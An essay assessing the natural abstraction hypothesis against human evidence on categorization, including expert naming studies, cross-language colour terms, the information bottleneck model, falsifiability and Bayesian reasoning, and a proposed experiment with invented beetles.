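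In *Object Categories and Expertise* (1991), Tanaka and Taylor tested this with 12 bird experts and 12 dog experts in each of three experiments. All had at least ten years' experience, and each group served as novices in the other's field. In their own field, the experts listed almost as many new features for a particular kind, such as a robin or a beagle, as for "bird" or "dog". In the other field, they listed far fewer for the particular kinds.

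The experts also named pictures as quickly as they could:

| Who named what | Finer name ("robin", "beagle") | Basic name ("bird", "dog") |
|---|---|---|
| Bird experts naming birds | 74% | 26% |
| Dog experts naming dogs | 40% | 60% |
| Both groups outside their field | 21% | 76% |

Tanaka and Taylor suggest that the dog experts preferred the finer names less strongly than the birdwatchers did because they mostly train, groom or breed one or two kinds of dog, while birdwatchers spend much of their time identifying species. If so, how finely people divide things depends on their purposes as well as their experience.

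In the last experiment, participants read a category name and confirmed that a picture matched it. Bird experts took 93 milliseconds longer to confirm that a dog was a beagle, for example, than that it was a dog. For birds, the finer judgement took them only 19 milliseconds longer. Dog experts showed a similar narrowing of the gap for dogs. Tanaka and Taylor concluded that experts gain quicker access to the finer categories but still have the basic ones.

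These results fit the idea that experts differ from novices only in how finely they divide things, but they are a weak test of it. The categories were already nested, since every beagle is a dog. Birdwatchers may also group birds from different families by how they feed, but they had no chance to show it. Such grouping is plausible because the bird experts listed more facts about behaviour and habitat for each kind of bird than the dog experts did.

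The novices knew most of the finer categories. After the naming task, the researchers asked participants to identify the pictures from outside their field by their finer names, and participants failed on only 3% of them. So the naming task mostly measured which level people use by default. *Familiarity effects on categorization levels of faces and objects* (2009) reports that this default can shift without expertise. Detailed knowledge about one particular thing was enough to make people identify it as that individual, as someone might think "Eiffel Tower" before "tower", and it made them slower to confirm the more general category.

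The level of detail at which people usually name things also differs between societies. According to Tanaka and Taylor, research on the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico found that they usually identify a plant at the level of "oak", where an English speaker might say "tree". It also found that Tzeltal children learn the finer names first. So neither level is the natural starting point for every learner.

Counting the words in a dictionary is a poor way to measure how finely people divide things. Language Log's *Linguistic relativity* describes a study in which Mongolian ranked among the top languages for words connected with horses. One of these words means a good racing or riding horse, which divides horses more finely, but another means to hobble a horse, which doesn't distinguish one kind of horse from another.

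### Colour names around the world

Researchers can show the same colours to people anywhere, and colour has no agreed taxonomy that guarantees nesting. In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared 20 languages. According to *Comparing Distributions of Color Words*, they found that languages have different numbers of basic colour terms, but the borders between colours tend to fall in roughly the same places. Italian, for example, has *azzurro* and *blu* where English has only "blue". Berlin and Kay also proposed that languages acquire colour terms in a sequence of seven stages. If each stage only split an existing category, the colour categories of languages at different stages would nest.

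Berlin, Kay and others carried out the World Color Survey to test these ideas more widely. According to *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*, it covered 110 unwritten languages, with about 24 speakers of each. Each speaker named the colours of 330 chips, shown one at a time in a fixed random order. The chips showed 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from white to black.

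Relativists argue that languages divide colours by convention, and that the words then influence how people think about colours. They have some good evidence. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* cites a comparison between speakers of English and Tarahumara, a Mexican language, in which people whose language has separate words for two colours exaggerated the difference between them.

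The most relevant case for nesting is Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea. Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff reported in 2000 that the border between two of its terms, *nol* and *wor*, runs through the colours that English speakers call green. The two languages' categories therefore cross, and neither language is simply a finer version of the other. If a third of the greens were *wor* and the rest *nol*, knowing that a colour is called "green" in English would leave 0.92 bits of uncertainty about its Berinmo name, out of a maximum of one bit.

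In 2003, Kay and Terry Regier replied to the relativists with a statistical analysis of the World Color Survey. They located the centre of each colour category in each language, then simulated surveys by shifting each language's whole set of categories randomly around colour space. The real centres clustered much more closely across languages than the simulated ones did. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* credits this analysis with establishing regularities after two decades of debate.

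The reply refutes the claim that languages divide colours arbitrarily, but it doesn't show that their categories are nested. Two categories can have nearby centres even if each includes colours that the other leaves out. The reply is also compatible with the finding that words influence judgements of colour. Given the evidence on both sides, languages could have roughly similar borders, with many categories nested and some crossing. The survey recorded each speaker's name for every chip, so researchers could calculate the conditional entropy for any pair of speakers to find out how common crossings are. But each speaker named each chip only once, so it would be hard to tell small crossings from inconsistent naming.

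### Simplicity against accuracy

*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) proposes that languages strike a nearly ideal balance between precision and simplicity in how they name colours. A word for every shade would be very precise, but speakers would have to learn thousands of words, while a single colour word would be simple but useless for distinguishing colours.

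In their model, a speaker sees a colour and forms a slightly blurred mental representation of it. She chooses a word, and a listener makes the best possible inference about which colour she saw. The complexity of the vocabulary is the information the word carries about the speaker's mental representation. Its accuracy is the information the word carries about the colour itself. The blurring means that accuracy can never exceed complexity. The best vocabulary is the one with the lowest value of

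complexity − β × accuracy

The parameter β determines how much complexity is worth accepting for greater accuracy. According to *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026), one more bit of accuracy in an ideal vocabulary requires β more bits of complexity.

To see what β does, suppose that red, orange, green and blue are equally common. The speaker always knows whether a colour was warm or cool, but can't be sure which colour it was. She gives the right colour a probability of 80% and the other colour in the same group 20%.

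| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| "Warm" and "cool" | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Four separate words | 2 bits | 1.28 bits |

Distinguishing warm from cool adds one bit of complexity and one bit of accuracy, so it is worthwhile when β is greater than 1. Moving from two words to four adds another bit of complexity but only 0.28 bits of accuracy, because the speaker's blurred impression limits how much any word can convey. Four strictly used words are therefore better than two only when β is above about 3.6.

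The model also lets speakers use words loosely, which makes the finer distinction worthwhile at a slightly lower β, above about 2.8. When β is 3, an ideal speaker who thinks she saw red uses the red word about 77% of the time and the orange word otherwise. When β is 5, she uses the red word 98% of the time. So new categories appear at definite thresholds, which fits Wentworth's view that abstractions are discrete, but the way people use them changes smoothly as β rises.

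Zaslavsky and colleagues found a sequence of such thresholds in the full colour model. They also found that real languages are close to the best possible balance, and that their colour systems resemble artificial ones that differ only in β. If so, much of the variation between languages is in resolution.

The resulting categories still needn't be nested. As with the teacher who divides marks into thirds, a new word for orange may cover some shades that used to be called red and others that used to be called yellow. Someone who hears a shade called "orange" then can't always tell whether a speaker without that word would call it red or yellow.

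The model also gives one reason people name the same colour inconsistently. If a shade lies between two categories, a vocabulary that lets speakers use either word can be as efficient as one with a sharp border. *Why do objects have many names?* (2024) found that this flexibility was efficient in English and Mandarin colour naming and the rigid alternatives it tested were worse. Speakers also choose a finer or coarser word to suit the situation. "Flowers" is enough if there is one bunch on the table, but someone choosing between several bunches may need to say "daisies". Two people who use different words for the same thing may therefore have the same categories.

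### A few patterns or a continuum

In 2009, Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown looked at individual speakers in the World Color Survey instead of averages for whole languages. They reported that the speakers' color naming fell into three to six recurring patterns, which they called motifs. The same motifs turned up in unrelated languages around the world, and most languages had more than one motif among their speakers.

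Each motif used some of the same stock of 11 colour categories. This resembles Wentworth's idea that people draw different concepts from one discrete set, and it counts against the view that a person's language determines how she divides colours. But Lindsey and Brown found the motifs with a clustering method, so, as with the penguin groups, the speakers may form a continuum. The range of three to six also suggests that the boundaries between the motifs aren't very sharp.

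The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, differ from each other even more. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports that many of the colours shown had no name for many speakers, and that speakers agreed little on the names of most of the others. Yet when the researchers compared the patterns in how individuals used their words, they found early forms of the colour categories common in other languages. On their account, the community as a whole has these categories, although few of its members have all of them.

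If people have no word for part of the colour range, a new word for that part fills a gap instead of splitting an old category. So a larger colour vocabulary isn't always a finer version of a smaller one.

In *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms*, Christoph Witzel pointed out that the colours in the Hadza study varied greatly in vividness. People may name vivid colours more consistently wherever they live, so the shared patterns could come partly from the choice of samples. Lindsey and colleagues replied that Witzel's analysis could help predict which samples people would agree about, but that it didn't change their conclusions. His objection also applies to the World Color Survey, which used the most vivid version available of each colour, because some colours come in much more vivid versions than others. A survey that kept vividness constant would show how much of the pattern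 remains.

### The world, the eye and communication

Even if everyone had the same colour categories, the reason might be shared human vision rather than the world. The trade-off model measures how close colours are in CIELAB, a colour space designed to match human vision, so a vocabulary that is nearly ideal in the model is nearly ideal for people with typical human eyes. An animal with other colour receptors would have a different colour space and probably different ideal categories, as Harwood would expect.

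The way the eye works may also explain some of the borders between colour categories. Many languages separate warm colours from cool ones. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* links a two-way division of colours to cone contrasts, which are differences between how strongly a colour and its background stimulate the eye's receptors.

How people divide colours also depends on what they need to talk about. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) concludes that neither factor is enough to explain colour naming alone. People talk about some colours more than others partly because of the things around them, so the world has some influence through communicative need. But this influence is weaker than the one Wentworth's view describes, because the world affects which distinctions are worth making without supplying ready-made clusters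 of colour.

*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) suggests how a vocabulary could become efficient without anyone designing it. Each generation learns words from the one before and uses them to communicate. Words that are hard to learn or don't help listeners tend to disappear. People who go through this process together will end up with similar categories even in a domain without natural boundaries.

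A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that colour is an unusually bad domain for it because the range of colours people see is continuous, whereas animals and household objects should have more structure of their own. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applied the same model to names for animals and containers. The model's series of ideal vocabularies reproduced parts of the order in which languages seem to acquire general names for animals. This is more encouraging for Wentworth than the colour results, though the model still depends on which animals people find similar.

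Later researchers have extended the model to words for relatives. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) cautions that the model usually assumes listeners are perfectly rational and never mishear a word, which isn't always realistic. A vocabulary that looks inefficient under those assumptions might work well in a noisy room.

Some shared meanings are hard to trace to clumps in the world. If many people in Amsterdam ride a heavy bike to work, then many people there ride a bike to work. The same inference fails for "an even number of people", because adding the riders of light bikes could make the total odd. In 1981, Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed that simple words for quantities in every language either support inferences of this kind, support the reverse inference as "few" does, or combine the two. Their proposal rules out a simple word for "an even number of", and no language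 seems to have one, although even numbers of cyclists are as common as odd ones and anyone who can count can recognise them. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) explain such regularities by how easy words are to learn and how well they serve communication.

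## Whether these explanations make the hypothesis unfalsifiable

These explanations let a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis account for almost any disagreement between two people. Suppose Grace and Paul share a garden and can't agree which plants are weeds. If Paul has never seen ground elder take over a flower bed, they have had different information. If Grace keeps bees and wants to keep the dandelions, they care about different things. If she can tell forty wild plants apart and he can tell only four, she divides them more finely. If none of this applies, the defender can say that "weed" isn't a natural abstraction, so the hypothesis never implied they would agree about it.

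Each answer is reasonable by itself, but together they seem to cover every possible disagreement, in which case nothing Grace and Paul said could count against the hypothesis. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay about which examples the theory ought to handle, allows for differences in surroundings, experience and senses, and also for some minds being bad at reasoning or generalising. This gives a defender another answer when the rest fail, which is that Paul hasn't thought about it properly.

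In a comment under *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood described a recurring exchange about the hypothesis. When he pointed out that many systems don't seem to converge on the same abstractions, the other person would call this obvious and move on to another part of the theory, without treating it as evidence against the hypothesis. Harwood found this confusing because most accounts of the hypothesis explicitly say that many systems will converge. He suggested that people stop using the name for a while and discuss what they think is true about the world.

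The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that falsifiability separates scientific hypotheses from pseudoscience. According to Runestone Academy's *Falsifiability*, a page from an online textbook, a hypothesis is falsifiable when some practical experiment would contradict it if it were false. The page says Stephen Wolfram's principle about natural processes as computations may fail this test because it includes the qualifier "almost" and doesn't define "obviously simple". The natural abstraction hypothesis has the same weakness, since nobody has put a number on its "wide variety", "approximately" or "most".

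### When people keep confusing each other

Wentworth said on AXRP that a sign of an unnatural concept is that people use the same word but "whenever they try to talk to each other, they just get really confused". This leads to circular reasoning if confusion is the only evidence that a concept is unnatural. Suppose a defender claims that people agree about natural abstractions, and a critic replies that people disagree about art. The defender answers that "art" can't be a natural abstraction, but his only evidence is that people disagree about it. His claim is now true whatever anyone observes, because he is using "natural" to mean "agreed on".

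Confusion is also an unreliable sign. British and American sports fans can confuse each other when they talk about "football", but only because they use one word for two clear concepts. Conversely, people who know the dates of the zodiac agree about who is a Sagittarius, although this tells them almost nothing about a person except roughly when her birthday is.

To avoid circular reasoning, defenders must judge whether a concept is natural without asking how many people share it. On AXRP, Filan mentioned the extreme case of an object made up of random bits of Jupiter, Mars and somebody's hat. We can tell that this is a poor abstraction without surveying anyone, because examining the bit of Jupiter tells us nothing about the hat. The anglers' "garbage fish" fails the same test, though less badly.

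Wentworth's reply to Harwood suggests another independent test. If reasoning without natural abstractions takes more computation or gives wrong answers, people who rely on an unnatural category should predict badly or take longer to get the right answer. Researchers could measure their accuracy and speed without knowing whether anyone else uses the category.

Wentworth also said on AXRP that some words, especially in politics, are under social pressure to be bad abstractions. This could explain confusion over a word like "extremist" without circular reasoning, provided that the hypothesis's defender identified the pressure before seeing how much people disagreed.

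It isn't always clear how to apply such tests. A commenter under *A Test Suite for Concepts* worries that "chair" may not be a natural abstraction. Rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats look very different, and we group them together because one person can sit on them. But Jenner and colleagues think cars are probably a natural abstraction in the same way trees are, even though people make cars for a purpose. If nobody can say beforehand whether "chair" is natural, then whether people agree about chairs isn't clear evidence for or against the hypothesis.

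### Harwood's four options

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood suggests four ways for defenders to restate the hypothesis so that his counterexamples don't refute it. Defenders could combine several of these ways.

One option is to write the exceptions into the hypothesis, which would then say that a wide variety of minds converge provided they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. Harwood thinks this stretches the phrase "wide variety". The revised hypothesis also comes close to what he calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, that minds will converge if they "are exactly the same in every respect".

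The restated hypothesis isn't trivial as long as the minds it covers still differ in ways that could have led them to different concepts. Grace and Paul may have weeded the same beds for ten years and want the same garden, yet have different temperaments, educations and first languages. If they agree about the plants, their agreement is still worth explaining. But each condition added to the hypothesis weakens its prediction.

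Defenders could instead make only the weaker claim that natural abstractions exist, and say that none of Harwood's counterexamples involves one. He would then ask which abstractions are natural, and whether any survive a change of senses, constraints or goals. Commenters proposed counting numbers, "full" and "empty", "atom" and "food". These are plausible candidates, but a few good examples don't show that most human concepts are natural.

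A more demanding option is to specify how similar two minds must be, and how similar their abstractions will then be. Altair makes a start by suggesting that small changes in goals cause only small changes in abstractions. Specifying both would do the most to make the hypothesis testable, because a critic could look for people whose concepts differ by more than the stated amount. Harwood had not found any work of this kind.

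Finally, defenders could claim that the world has an objective set of abstractions without claiming that most minds use it. Harwood compares this to general relativity, which may be the correct way to think about gravity even though many intelligent creatures will never learn it. Some won't care about gravity, some will live before anyone has developed the mathematics, and others will find the mathematics too hard.

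This version implies nothing about agreement between people. To recover a prediction about minds, someone would have to prove that these abstractions are also the most useful ones. Harwood suggests trying to show that if a goal doesn't fit the objective abstractions, a mind can't achieve it any better than by acting at random. Jenner and colleagues noted in 2023 that no theorem yet implied any form of convergence between minds.

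### Some concepts or most concepts

Much of the confusion comes from conflating two claims. The weaker is that some natural abstractions exist, which a single good example can establish. The stronger is that most human concepts are natural abstractions.

Disagreement among people hardly affects the weaker claim. If everyone had a different concept of a penguin, the temperature of a gas would still summarize its molecules' motion very well. The evidence for the weaker claim comes mainly from physics and the success of science. Wentworth argues in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* that small summaries of large systems must exist fairly often, or science couldn't work the way it does. This is a good argument, and it would hold even if people disagreed about nearly everything else.

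The stronger claim, that most everyday concepts are natural, can be tested with evidence about people, because every concept found to be unnatural counts against it. Suppose researchers picked 40 everyday nouns at random and had an independent test of whether each was natural. Even if only half of all everyday nouns were natural, there would be less than a 1% chance that 12 or fewer of the 40 would pass. So if only 12 passed, the claim would be hard to defend.

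The result would depend on what the researchers counted as a concept. A commenter under *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that distance is a natural abstraction but the metre isn't, since other cultures measured in cubits or stadia. A list with many units of measurement, ranks and public holidays would make human concepts look less natural than a list of animals would. The researchers would therefore have to choose the list before running the tests.

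The stronger claim still doesn't guarantee that two people share any concepts, since they may use different natural abstractions. A further claim in the list by Jenner and colleagues connects the hypothesis to agreement: minds with general abilities can learn any natural abstraction once they encounter what it describes. If that is right, finding a concept that a capable person can't learn would be evidence against the hypothesis, but finding that someone merely lacks a concept would not.

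Jenner and colleagues allow an exception for abstractions that are too complex for a human brain. This exception can't explain much disagreement between people. If Grace has a concept, it isn't too complex for a human brain, and Paul should usually be able to learn it too.

A defender can switch from one claim to the other without noticing. He may cite shared human concepts as evidence that minds converge, then answer a report of disagreement by saying he meant only that some natural abstractions exist. This may have happened in the conversations that Harwood found confusing.

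### What the excuses cost

A small calculation shows why a defender can't use these answers freely and also count human agreement as evidence. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and is about to learn whether people agree about some concept. She thinks the probability that they disagree is 0.2 if the hypothesis is true and 0.6 if it is false.

If they disagree, Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

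(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

If they agree, it is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67

Now suppose she decides that the hypothesis also allows for differences in information, purpose and fineness, and for unnatural concepts. Each allowance makes disagreement more likely under the hypothesis:

| Probability of disagreement if the hypothesis is true | Belief after disagreement | Belief after agreement |
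|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, disagreement is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false, so neither agreement nor disagreement changes her mind. She no longer has to treat disputes over which plants are weeds as evidence against the hypothesis, but she also can't support it by pointing out how quickly toddlers learn what "apple" means.

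Putting the probability of disagreement at 0.6 may be honest. If the hypothesis allows for all these differences, it never made disagreement unlikely. The mistake is to use 0.2 when people agree and 0.6 when they don't.

These figures also overstate how strongly agreement would support the hypothesis, since even people who doubt it expect humans to agree a good deal. Suppose the probability of disagreement is 0.05 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. Agreement would then raise the probability of the hypothesis only from 0.5 to 0.58, while disagreement would lower it to 0.14. This fits the view of Jenner and colleagues that similarities between human minds are only weak evidence that all minds converge, and that psychology may be more useful for finding evidence against convergence.

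An excuse for a disagreement can still lead to evidence about the hypothesis if it suggests another test. Suppose our observer thinks the probability of disagreement is 0.6 whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the quarrel over weeds leaves her belief at 0.5. The defender says that Paul has seen too few gardens. The observer thinks that if Paul spends a summer weeding, the chance that he and Grace will agree by autumn is 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.5 if it is false. Her belief will then rise to 0.64 if they agree and fall to 0.17 if they don't.

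### Invisible crystal and an unseen planet

Philosophers of science distinguish between ad hoc rescues, which only protect a theory from an awkward result, and auxiliary assumptions, which scientists can test separately. Scientists need auxiliary assumptions because almost no theory makes predictions by itself.

In 1610, Galileo reported seeing mountains and valleys on the Moon through his telescope. This contradicted followers of Aristotle, who held that heavenly bodies were perfect spheres. One of them, Lodovico delle Colombe, answered that a transparent crystal filled the valleys, so the Moon was still perfectly smooth. Nobody could detect the crystal. Galileo replied that he could just as well claim that the crystal formed enormous invisible mountains.

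Astronomers in the 1840s faced a similar problem, because Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams separately worked out that the pull of an unseen planet could explain this. Their assumption reconciled Newton's theory with the observations, but it also implied that a good telescope pointed at the right part of the sky would reveal the planet. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the place Le Verrier had calculated.

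A testable assumption can also turn out to be false. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. The oddity remained a problem for Newton's theory until Einstein explained it with general relativity in 1915.

Popper accepted auxiliary assumptions only if they made a theory more testable. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, by contrast, thought it reasonable for scientists to protect the central claims of a research programme by adjusting the assumptions around them, and he thought one awkward result seldom refutes a programme. He called a programme progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain what people already know.

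By either standard, "Paul hasn't seen enough gardens" is like the crystal if the defender knows nothing about Paul's past and infers his inexperience from the disagreement, but like Neptune if the defender can find out what Paul has seen and predicts that he will change his mind after a summer of weeding.

Lakatos's standard also requires some successful predictions, so explaining away disagreement isn't enough. Jenner and colleagues found it worrying in 2023 that there had been no major empirical tests almost two years after Wentworth announced his project, though the lack of tests doesn't refute the hypothesis.

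### How to test each explanation

Researchers can test every explanation if they measure its supposed cause before they look at the disagreement. This table shows what they would need to measure for each explanation, and what should happen if it is right.

| Explanation | Measure in advance | If the explanation is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different observations | What each person has seen, heard or handled | The gap closes once they have the same experience | The gap remains |
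| Different relevance | What each person wants to do | Each can reproduce the other's categories once she knows the purpose | They can't, even with the purpose and the information |
| Different resolution | Who makes more distinctions | The finer categories nest inside the coarser ones | The categories cross |
| Unnatural concept | Whether the category predicts anything that nobody used to define it | People disagree mainly about categories that predict little | They disagree as much about categories that predict a lot |
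| Poor reasoning | How well each person predicts new cases | The disagreement is mostly among people who predict badly | Good predictors disagree as much |
| Small differences at the edges | How consistent each person is on a retest | People fall into a few distinct versions | One version shades smoothly into the next |

Some of these tests need safeguards. If Grace and Paul talk while they weed, he may just learn which plants she calls weeds, and their agreement will show little about the plants, so they should have the same experience separately. Paul could also reproduce Grace's categories by memorising a list, so the test should use a few examples and then ask about plants that neither of them has sorted before.

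The test for discreteness is the hardest to set up, because Wentworth accepts small differences between people. Jenner and colleagues say the ambiguity has to be small enough that separate abstractions don't blend into each other, but they give no limit. They also point out that no theorem available in 2023 showed that abstractions are discrete. If people's versions of a concept varied smoothly, this would count against the hypothesis without contradicting any theorem.

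The defender also has to say which explanation applies before seeing the results. Suppose the hypothesis is false, and each of the six explanations still has a 30% chance of passing its test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

A defender of the hypothesis who can choose an explanation after seeing the result would therefore nearly always find one that fits. If he has to choose before seeing it, he has only a 30% chance of being right by luck.

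The explanations can fail, and the human studies already include some tests of this kind. The relevance explanation passed when the researchers asked the Wisconsin anglers about habitat, but the resolution explanation failed for the Berinmo and English colour categories.

### What would count against the hypothesis

The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be two capable people with the same information whose categories cross and stay different, and who can't learn each other's categories. Each of these conditions rules out one of the defender's explanations. If the difference lasts for weeks, it isn't a slip. If the categories cross, the two people don't differ only in how finely they divide things. If neither person can learn to reproduce the other's categories, even after hearing what they are for, a difference in purpose isn't enough to explain the disagreement. And if both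 predict new cases well from the same information, neither inexperience nor poor reasoning explains it.

The result would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis if the categories were of things that should have natural abstractions, such as animals or tools. It would take many such cases to refute the claim that most human concepts are natural. Wentworth accepted a similar standard for minds in general in his reply to Harwood.

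Researchers could look for this result with invented animals, which would let them control what everyone knows. Suppose they design six kinds of beetle. Each kind has its own shell pattern and its own leg shape, so either is enough to identify it. The beetles nest under bark, in soil or in reeds, and each place has one kind that eats wheat and one that eats potatoes. Knowing what a beetle eats therefore gives no information about where it nests, much like the halves and the rim in Harwood's pixel game.

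The experiment could work like this:

1. Two hundred volunteers study the same pictures of beetles for the same number of hours. Half learn to predict what each beetle eats, and half learn to predict where it nests.
2. The researchers warn everyone that a different question will follow and that it will pay better, but don't reveal what it is. Volunteers then have a reason to learn about beetles in general.
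3. Each volunteer predicts the diet or nest of some new beetles. The main analysis includes only those who reach a score that the researchers fixed in advance.
4. Each volunteer sorts the beetles into groups that go together, and does so again two weeks later.
5. Volunteers who learned about diet then see six shells, one of each kind, with the nesting place for each. They have to say where some new beetles nest, but can see only the legs. The other volunteers do the same for diet.

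The last step is the most important. Someone who has noticed which shells go with which legs can answer nearly every question, but someone who has learned only which shells and legs belong to wheat-eaters will be right about nests a third of the time, because she can't tell which of the six shells goes with a given pair of legs.

If Wentworth is right, most of the capable volunteers should do well, because the six kinds were there to find and they had a reason to learn them. If goals shape concepts as strongly as they do in the pixel game, most should do little better than chance. The sorting task alone would do little to decide between the two views, since both allow for different default groups.

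The worst result for the hypothesis would be if volunteers who predicted well in their own task kept guessing in the other, even after more examples, and made the same crossing groups two weeks later. A defender could not attribute the disagreement to differences in information, because everyone had studied the same beetles and then received the missing facts. The defender also could not call the kinds unnatural, because the researchers had built them to meet the conditions for a natural latent.

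A second set of beetles would help to measure how much agreement comes from the volunteers themselves. Its shells and legs would be combined at random, with diet depending only on the shell and nesting place only on the legs. This set would contain no kinds to discover, so if people who practised different tasks still sorted its beetles alike, it would probably be because they have similar eyes and habits of attention. Any agreement about the original beetles beyond this level would be due to the six kinds.

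A result that supported the hypothesis would be less informative than one that counted against it, because the researchers created the kinds themselves. It would show that people with different goals find the same structure when it is clear, but not that most real things have such structure. To test whether they do, researchers could use a few dozen real moth species that the volunteers had never seen, and ask about their habitats, food and flying seasons. They would have to check beforehand, with separate data, how well the moths' features predict each other. If volunteers with different tasks failed to converge even where the features predicted each other well, their disagreement would be much harder to explain away than one about weeds.
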